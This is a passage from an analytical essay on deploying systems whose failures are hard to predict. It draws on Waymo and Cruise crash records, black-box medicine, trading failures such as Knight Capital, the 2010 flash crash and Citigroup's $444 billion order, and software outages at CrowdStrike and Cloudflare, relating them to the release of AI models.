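By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

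These comparisons require some judgement. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures leave out motorways, and the results apply only to the places Waymo serves. Analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

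An independent check by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher than people's.

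Kalra and Groves asked about deaths, and even 271.3 million miles is too short a distance to answer their question. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. A later section covers how many test miles a precise comparison would take.

Waymo's record strongly supports letting its cars drive in those cities. It is weaker support for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo owned its cars and opened its service to the public gradually, in one city in 2020 and three more over the next four years. Its cars became much safer than human drivers without the mass sales that Kalra and Groves imagined. Nobody knows whether selling less developed cars to the public in 2020 would have saved more lives.

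Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows what can happen when outsiders can't check a company's safety. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said it had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

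One terrible crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, and they might have been safer. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because companies don't have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does. Kalra had been right to fear a backlash, though this one ended Cruise's service while the rest of the industry kept operating.

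In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of American state safety officials still complains that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths. The complaint is fair in Waymo's case, because Waymo can compare its own crash rate with that record. The argument from delay needs both a known baseline and a measured failure rate, and for Cruise the public had only the baseline.

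Nobody can say how much harm a month's delay in releasing a general-purpose model would do, because often nobody knows how many frauds, bad medical decisions or useful discoveries would have happened without it. When researchers do measure a baseline, the result can weaken the case for release. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, people named illnesses more reliably without a chatbot than with one, so withholding it would not have made them worse at that task.

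Averages can also hide the risk of a large shared failure. Suppose cars that save 185 lives a year all run the same software, and each year there is a 10% chance that a bad update kills 2,000 people. The expected loss of 200 lives a year exceeds the 185 saved, although the record would look excellent in most years. Road crashes tend to happen one at a time, but a frontier model that helped someone carry out a large cyberattack might do more harm in a day than in all its previous use.

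### We don't understand drugs or minds either

In April 2023, Sundar Pichai said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that people in his field call part of AI systems a "black box". The interviewer asked why Google had turned such a system loose on society when it didn't fully understand how it worked. Pichai answered, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

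Medicine offers a precedent for using systems that nobody fully understands, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. Meanwhile, many treatments that had a plausible explanation turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that regulators should ask for good evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate, and shouldn't prefer a less accurate one just because they can explain it.

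A randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, which is a strong argument against requiring an explanation in every case. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo by chance, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things the researchers haven't thought of. If many more people recover in the drug group, the drug is the likely reason.

But the trial provides the assurance that an explanation would otherwise provide. It tests a particular substance at a particular dose, in a defined group of patients, for a stated purpose. The substance stays the same after approval, and doctors report side effects. London likewise wanted medical AI confined to tasks for which someone had verified its accuracy. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, its maker may update it every few weeks, and people can use it for things that nobody has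 tested. The comparison with aspirin therefore doesn't justify releasing a chatbot unless its maker has done something comparable to aspirin's trials.

Accuracy on past records is no substitute for a trial. In a well-known example that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers in the 1990s had trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as emergencies and gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the most accurate system, an opaque neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might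 have learned others they couldn't see.

Employers, insurers and courts have long experience of how people fail, so we do not have to rely on theory alone to predict human behaviour. We know that tired drivers crash and that people with a financial interest distort the truth, and we use licences, audits and limits on working hours to guard against such failings. We also make doctors train for years under supervision before they can treat patients alone. Pichai's comparison would be a better defence of a model that had gone through something similar.

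Human mistakes are also more varied than a model's. If one doctor has an odd blind spot, a colleague may notice it, and the doctor can harm only a limited number of patients. A model's blind spot is present in every copy. If three doctors each miss a certain illness 10% of the time, independently, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. If a hospital instead asks three copies of a model that always misses the same 10% of cases, all three will miss it in one case in ten.

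Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, accepted the comparison with drugs but saw it as a warning. In essays published in 2019 he used the term "intellectual debt" for the practice of using things that work for unknown reasons and leaving the explanation for later. This is often sensible, as it was with aspirin, but machine learning makes it much easier to do. Zittrain feared that people would then have less reason to look for explanations at all.

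He was particularly worried about these debts combining. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs. One set its price for a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the prices by about 27% every round, so a book that started at $100 would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds. The textbook's actual price eventually passed $23 million. Anyone who saw both rules could easily have predicted this, but it would have been impossible to predict if the programs had been opaque.

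Zittrain pointed out that drugs pose the same difficulty. Doctors who know how two medicines work can often predict that the combination will be dangerous, but otherwise someone has to test it. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Companies that release agents to work with other companies' agents have a similar problem, except that the agents keep changing and nobody has a list of the pairs.

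## What investigations of trading failures found

Programs routinely interact in financial markets as the booksellers' pricing programs did, with thousands of firms' programs reacting to one another's orders in fractions of a second. When something goes badly wrong, regulators can demand the records. Their investigations suggest that it is fair to call the American market crash of May 2010 unpredictable, since programs from many firms combined in a way that none of the firms had designed. Ordinary checks would very probably have prevented the losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, so those losses should not be called unpredictable.

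### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

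In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a function that counted the shares traded and stopped the router once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody noticed that it would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

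In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

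Installing the code in stages probably could not have revealed the mistake. The exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so before then presumably no orders carried the flag that set off the old code.

That morning, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

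Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Rolling back is usually a sensible response to a bad release, but the old version still contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began to fail too. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back, and it lost more than $460 million.

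The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, as could a test of Power Peg in 2005 or a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight could also have limited the loss without knowing anything about Power Peg. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. If the positions grew steadily to their final $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. Even a limit of $200 million, if connected, would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

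Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In an SEC press release (2013), the official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Asking this does not require predicting how the component will malfunction.

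Missing checks look obvious once an investigator knows where the fault was. Other brokers probably had unused code on their servers too, and the SEC's order can't show how unusual Knight was. But the case for a working limit doesn't depend on hindsight, because Knight had decided before the failure that the account should hold no more than $2 million.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official report that September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reproduces the report's summary.

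Markets were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program designed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon started selling them on. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume called for another 2,430 contracts of selling. The rule made sense only if heavy trading meant there were many willing buyers, and this time there were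 few.

At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then stabilised and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving so fast, which left some orders without a serious buyer or seller. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

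Waddell & Reed gave its trading records to Nanex, a firm that analyses market data. According to ai-CIO, Nanex concluded that the fund's program had stopped selling whenever prices fell sharply, that most of its sales came during the rebound, and that other firms had caused the crash by aggressively reselling the contracts. The official figures partly support this, as they show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the pause. But the 35,000 sold in the 13 minutes before the pause made up about two fifths of long-term investors' net selling in that period.

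In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for the crash, accusing him of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked this using order records accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found that orders placed as far from the market price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They supported the earlier official explanation, and argued that even if Sarao had set off the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

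Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that public reports of trades in a major share fund had become increasingly late. The recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. They couldn't tell whether the delays had helped cause the crash or were only a symptom of it, which also leaves some doubt about whether the five-second pause ended it.

Experts with nearly complete records still disagreed about the cause six years later, so nobody could have predicted the details beforehand. Nobody can rerun the day without one of the programs either, because firms keep their code private. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

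Even so, someone could have questioned one choice described in the official account, the decision to sell quickly in a nervous market without regard to price. In an earlier sale, the same fund company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, partly by manual trading and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The company could have foreseen that selling the new way might get it a bad price, but it had much less reason to expect that shares in unrelated companies would trade for a penny.

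### What Citigroup's limits stopped

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value, which created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes in unusual detail what each safeguard then did.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
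| Order entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader had checked the order's value on the screen. The software would normally have multiplied 58 million by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 instead. The screen therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A box then appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

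The staff who usually monitored such orders were on leave. The desk covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and phoned other desks to find out why the market was falling. Another team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and one European index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the order starting to trade.

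The automatic limits worked much better than the people and the warnings. Only 0.3% of the mistaken order was sold, partly because another program was spreading the sales over the day, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

A limit on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion, 69 times the intended sale. Even a limit that high can catch an error this large. Citigroup had also loosened another control during the market turmoil of March 2020, letting a share's price move by 15% instead of 5% before trading stopped, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident.

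The trading algorithm did what Citigroup expected, and typing a number into the wrong box is a familiar mistake. This failure was therefore unchecked, like Knight's, even though nobody could have predicted which trader would make the mistake or when.

### Can good organisation prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) explains that his theory, which grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, depends on complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when one event can lead to another in ways that nobody planned and operators don't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each part feeds directly into the next, with little time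 for anyone to step in. Perrow thought extra safety devices could even make matters worse by adding interactions or making people overconfident.

Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, and credited their safety to good management. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank. However, most of these organisations are public bodies and do not have to satisfy shareholders or keep up with competitors.

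Knight's failed rollback is a good example of what worried Perrow, because removing apparently faulty code activated even worse code, and staff had only minutes to work out why. But a second technician could have prevented the emergency. The 2010 crash fits his theory much better, because even a better-managed firm would not have known what all the others were about to do.

Min and Borch think both theories apply to automated trading. They drew on 189 interviews with market participants between 2017 and 2020, and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. At Tyler, they interviewed 18 people, visited three times and read internal incident reports. Borch also led the research on traders' attitudes to opaque models.

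In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that connected Tyler to the Chicago exchange. The network company had laid them far apart so that one would survive if the other failed. Tyler's program ran on a server beside the exchange and could carry on trading, but staff could no longer monitor it at full speed. They decided that their slower tool wasn't good enough and used the firm's kill switch, which cancels all outstanding orders. They could make this decision without knowing what the program would do next, because it depended only on whether they could monitor it properly.

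This was a cautious decision, but it took almost 30 minutes. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost over $300 million in that time. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster if the trading itself had failed, but they still conclude that people need automatic controls to back them up.

In 2018 Tyler also paid a law firm to put it through a simulated market disaster and then the kind of questioning it could expect from regulators. Staff had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make the disaster possible, and afterwards strengthened some of their monitoring procedures. Tyler is probably more careful than most firms, and it may have agreed to be named because it wanted to be known for this. Min and Borch cross-checked what staff told them but did not compare accident rates, so their study can't show how many accidents such precautions prevent.

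The investigations' most important finding for the "limited damage" reason is that a precaution that protects one firm may harm the market. In 2010 many firms' programs stopped trading when different sources of price data disagreed. Each firm had good reason not to trade on data that might be wrong, but by stopping they left the market with even fewer buyers. According to the official report, these pauses were not a dominant cause, though later researchers, including Aldrich and colleagues, have argued that the data problems mattered more.

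Automatic orders to sell when a price falls too far can have a similar effect. Suppose a share trades at 100 and five funds have orders to sell if it falls to 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90. If each sale lowers the price by 2, an initial fall to 98 will set off all five orders and take the price to 88. Each fund limited its own loss, but together they turned a 2% fall into a 12% one. The funds couldn't have planned for this, because such orders stay hidden until the price triggers them.

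It is hard to judge this danger from a good record in calm markets. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of how well markets work in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse. Min and Borch suggest that regulators consider requiring market makers, the firms that specialise in offering to buy and sell, to stay in the market when it becomes turbulent. They admit that regulators would have to balance this against a firm's need to use its kill switch.

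### Rules for programs that may misbehave

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it was in force by July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule also covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection, so a broker can't use the "responsibility elsewhere" reason and leave the customer to judge the risk.

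Knight had assessed itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

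An advisory committee set up after the 2010 crash wanted firms to demonstrate, before they used an algorithm, that they had carefully evaluated how it would operate in a number of scenarios, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. This would have helped most with dangers that somebody could foresee.

Since 2018, the EU's MiFID II directive has required firms that use trading algorithms to test and monitor their systems, set suitable limits, prevent mistaken orders and plan for failures. Min and Borch point out that the directive doesn't define "suitable" or "effective", so a firm might comply on paper without making the market much safer. More detailed EU standards, known as RTS 6, fill in some of the gaps by requiring, for example, a kill function and limits on what a new algorithm may trade when a firm first deploys it.

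None of these rules requires a firm to predict everything its program will do. They allow the "limited damage" reason, provided that the firm has effective limits and checks that they work. Trading suits this approach unusually well, because a program does harm mainly by sending orders, and a separate control can check each order's size and price before it is sent. Knight could have capped what its router bought without understanding the router, whereas bad medical advice from a chatbot has no comparable number to cap.

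These rules mostly limit firms individually, however, so a crash like the one on 6 May 2010 could happen even if every firm stayed within its limits. Pauses imposed by an exchange are a better defence against this because they stop all the programs in a market together. After the 2010 crash, the SEC introduced them for every share in the S&P 500. But Min and Borch note that the New York Stock Exchange's own trading halts did not calm the market that day, while the futures pause in Chicago was followed by a recovery. Pauses may need to cover connected markets if traders can go elsewhere.

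### Whether firms follow them

Citigroup's record suggests that a large bank can have many controls without knowing which ones work. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes repeated warnings about the firm's trading controls from 2018 onwards. In November 2020, 18 months before the $444 billion order, internal auditors examined 31 controls in the business where the order later occurred and judged only 61% of them effective. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on other desks changed one automatic limit about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of those changes raised the limit.

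Citigroup was working on many of these problems and keeping the regulator informed, but some important gaps remained in May 2022. The two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, describes it as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. This case involved only one bank, so it isn't evidence of how common such problems are, but the regulator had written to firms in August 2020 about trading-control problems across the market and the industry's lack of progress in fixing them.

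The regulator expects firms to test their algorithms and risk controls before use and periodically afterwards. An earlier Citigroup failure shows why the controls need their own tests. In January 2021 the firm decided to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the control against duplicate orders. In May the router generated 1,066,493 orders from a single client's order before staff stopped it.

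The exchange had noticed something odd, but Citigroup's own risk staff had received no alert because the control that should have sent one was off. The lack of alerts had made it look as if nothing was wrong. Citigroup had been testing its systems one at a time, but to find out whether a lack of alerts means that there are no problems or that a control has failed, a firm has to send deliberately faulty orders through all of its connected systems and see whether anything stops them.

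## What studies of software outages found

Engineers who run large online services seldom promise that a new version will work. They argue, with some truth, that perfect reliability is the wrong target, that some faults appear only at full scale, and that small, frequent changes are safer than large, rare ones. But postmortems and a study of 198 past failures suggest that engineers could have prevented or contained many of the worst outages without predicting what would trigger them.

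### An allowance for failure

In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, Google engineers credit Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability engineering team, with realising that 100% reliability is usually the wrong target. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, this is because each further improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last and slows down work on new features. Users may not notice the improvement either, since someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

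Google gives a service an "error budget", the amount of failure that its target allows. A service with a 99.9% target may fail 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes and sets the budget for a quarter. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget is left. If failures use it up, releases stop while staff work on testing and reliability.

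An error budget gives developers and reliability engineers a common rule, even though companies tend to judge developers on how quickly they release and reliability engineers on how stable the service is. Developers who have nearly used up their budget have a reason to ask for more testing themselves. The rule works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A team that keeps running out can also lower its reliability target, which may be sensible for a video site but would be worrying for an ambulance service.

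Error budgets suit outages because one minute offline is much like another, and the service comes back afterwards. Most of the users who put up with the failures also get the new features. Leaks of private data are different, as Google's example of a contacts application shows. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the service keeps running. But if the application shows one user's contacts to another, Google thinks it should take down the entire service, because it prefers a long outage to a few more leaks. It therefore can't be treating a leak as just another error to subtract from the budget.

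The budget also stops releases only after failures have happened, which is too late if a failure has killed someone or published a secret. Where harm can't be undone, a company needs to limit how much damage a single failure can do.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). Part of CrowdStrike's program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company sends new detection rules as data, without changing the program.

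CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February. It had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, and a wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that had no wildcard in the last field. The program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

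CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule by hand and with 12 automated test cases, but always with a wildcard in the field involved in the outage. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but its designers had wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be present. In an earlier statement, CrowdStrike (2024) said it had released the rules because of the tests in March, its trust in the checking program, and the success of previous releases. The last of these is the "good results" reason. None of the earlier rules, including three that had worked in April, had used the faulty part, so no number of such successes would have shown that the new rules were safe.

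CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages. A trial on a few hundred machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a machine with the new rule crashed at the next relevant message from its operating system. CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also tests every field with non-wildcard values, and it added checks that the two numbers match and that the program never reads past the last value. Engineers wrote the check on the numbers on the day of the crash, so it was evidently easy to write once they knew it was needed.

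### A gradual change with a global effect

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to classify visitors as people or bots. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses to do this. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

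That morning, engineers were changing permissions in the database behind the file. The query that built the file didn't specify which set of tables to use, because until then it could access only one. The new permissions gave it access to a second set, so it listed features twice. The file now exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200 features, which had seemed generous because the model normally used about 60. The software detected the excess but crashed because nobody had written code to handle that error. An older version kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned real people away.

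Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but a single updated part of the database could produce a bad file for the entire network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find, because the network kept recovering and failing again depending on which part of the database had produced the latest file. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which ran on someone else's machines, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the errors within three minutes, but it took nearly three hours to stop the bad files.

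Tests missed the fault because, as Cloudflare later said, the code relied on its inputs always being valid. The company had trusted a file from its own systems, and one of its first remedies was to check such files as strictly as files from customers.

Both companies had a reason to send data everywhere at once, since attackers change their methods quickly and a slow defence leaves customers exposed. This "cost of delay" is real, but it doesn't justify skipping a trial altogether. Trying each new file on a few machines for one minute would have reduced protection for Cloudflare's customers very little.

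Seventeen days later Cloudflare had another global outage. It was gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with the change, so engineers switched the tool off. They considered this harmless, and according to Cloudflare they used a system that sent changes to the whole network at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that the failure affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes.

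By the spring of 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in stages, and its software could fall back on the last good file if it couldn't read a new one. The company says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before it was detected.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage that this safety programme itself caused. Engineers were automating the risky manual job of removing customers' internet addresses on request. The new program was supposed to query the database for addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank and received every address instead. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. The rest were unaffected because the program worked through the blocks gradually. Tests had covered what a customer would do, but not what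 the program might do by itself. The outage fits Perrow's warning that safety measures can add new ways to fail.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged configuration changes take a lot of work, slow down development and make little sense for smaller companies. A start-up with 200 customers can reasonably do without them. The argument gets weaker as a company grows, because one bad configuration file can harm many more people.

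### What 198 failures had in common

Companies choose which failures to write about, so postmortems may give a distorted picture. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) instead took a random sample of 198 severe failures from the public fault records of five popular open-source systems that store or process data across many machines, including Cassandra and Redis. They included only failures from 2010 onwards and left out those that probably came from developers' own tests. Two researchers examined each failure separately. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their normal access.

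A unit test, a small program that tests one part of the software, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures. Three machines or fewer were enough for 98% of them, and only one failure required more than a thousand. This weakens the claim that such faults appear only at full scale. Some do, and in *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure*, Smith (2026) attributes five outages in one month to rapid growth in the use of GitHub's services. But a large system usually reveals a fault because more things happen to it, and the same fault could occur in a smaller system.

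Ninety-two percent of the catastrophic failures happened because the software detected a minor error and then handled it badly. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was trivial. Developers had left the error-handling code practically empty, written it to shut everything down for too many kinds of error, or left a "TODO" note to finish it later. Unfinished code marked with one such note brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, running the error-handling code once in a test would have exposed the fault. Simple checks could therefore have caught 58%, while another 34% involved error-handling faults that were much harder to find.

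The engineers could fairly say that they hadn't foreseen how these failures would begin, but that may still be a poor excuse for the outages. Most of the failures required several events, usually in a particular order. If 50 kinds of event can happen to a system, there are 50³, or 125,000, possible sequences of three, and no one will test them all. But testers can force each piece of error-handling code to run without knowing what might trigger it. Cloudflare could have found its fault by giving the traffic software an oversized file, without anticipating a change to database permissions.

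These percentages may not hold for other software. With only 48 catastrophic failures, the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 percentage points either way. All five systems do similar work, and the sample probably includes too few configuration mistakes, because people tend to report those elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues also cite a study of an IBM operating system in the late 1980s, in which faulty error recovery caused only 36% of the high-impact failures. Better error handling also wouldn't remove the original faults, and dotat.at's *Paper review* notes that the study isn't about root causes.

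### One fault among many

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in his essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain many small faults and keep working anyway. A disaster usually happens only when several faults combine. A fault that seems obvious afterwards, like Knight's unused code, was one of many beforehand, which in Cook's view makes it easy to be unfair to the people involved.

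Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the trivial mistakes described above, and ran it on nine systems with 36,745 pieces of error-handling code. It produced 615 warnings, of which they judged 121 to be bugs, 379 to be bad practice and 115 to be false alarms. The program couldn't identify which of them might lead to a disaster, and sometimes the developers didn't know either. In one piece of error-handling code, somebody had written "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." An engineer could only have guessed which warning pointed to the cause of the next big outage.

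But one engineer, spending an hour on each, could deal with all 615 warnings in about four months. Yuan and colleagues found that using their program and fixing what it found would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in four of the five systems they sampled. Cook's argument is a good defence of an engineer who missed a particular fault, but a much weaker one of a company that could have checked every fault of that type with little effort, without needing to know which one mattered. The makers of a language model have no such list of warnings to check.

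### Faster releases and AI-written code

One argument for small, frequent releases is that they make the cause of a failure easier to find. If a company releases 100 changes together and the service breaks, any of them could be the cause. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), an annual survey from a research programme at Google, Gene Kim recalls that releases used to be so dangerous that companies dared to make them only once a year. Research in 2013 then suggested that reliability required smaller and much more frequent releases. However, small changes can have large effects. CrowdStrike's update added two rules, and Cloudflare's outage began with a change to permissions.

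DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. The survey measures throughput by how often and how quickly teams release changes and how fast they recover from a bad release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that teams make only because of an incident. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but also more instability. In the 2024 survey, it was associated with worse results on both. Harvey (2026) was still presenting the 2025 results in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk posted in October 2026, so they appear to be the latest.

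Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI speeds up development and so exposes weaknesses in testing and other controls. This is plausible, but a survey can't establish it, because teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways. Suppose that 20% of releases fail in teams under heavy deadline pressure and 10% in other teams, whether or not they use AI. If 80 of 100 pressured teams use AI heavily, but only 20 of 100 other teams do, the average failure rate will be 18% for heavy users and 12% for the rest, even though AI makes no difference.

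Deadline pressure is a realistic alternative explanation. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability "kind of comes second". A company could get better evidence by giving AI tools to some of its teams at random and comparing their failures with the other teams' failures.

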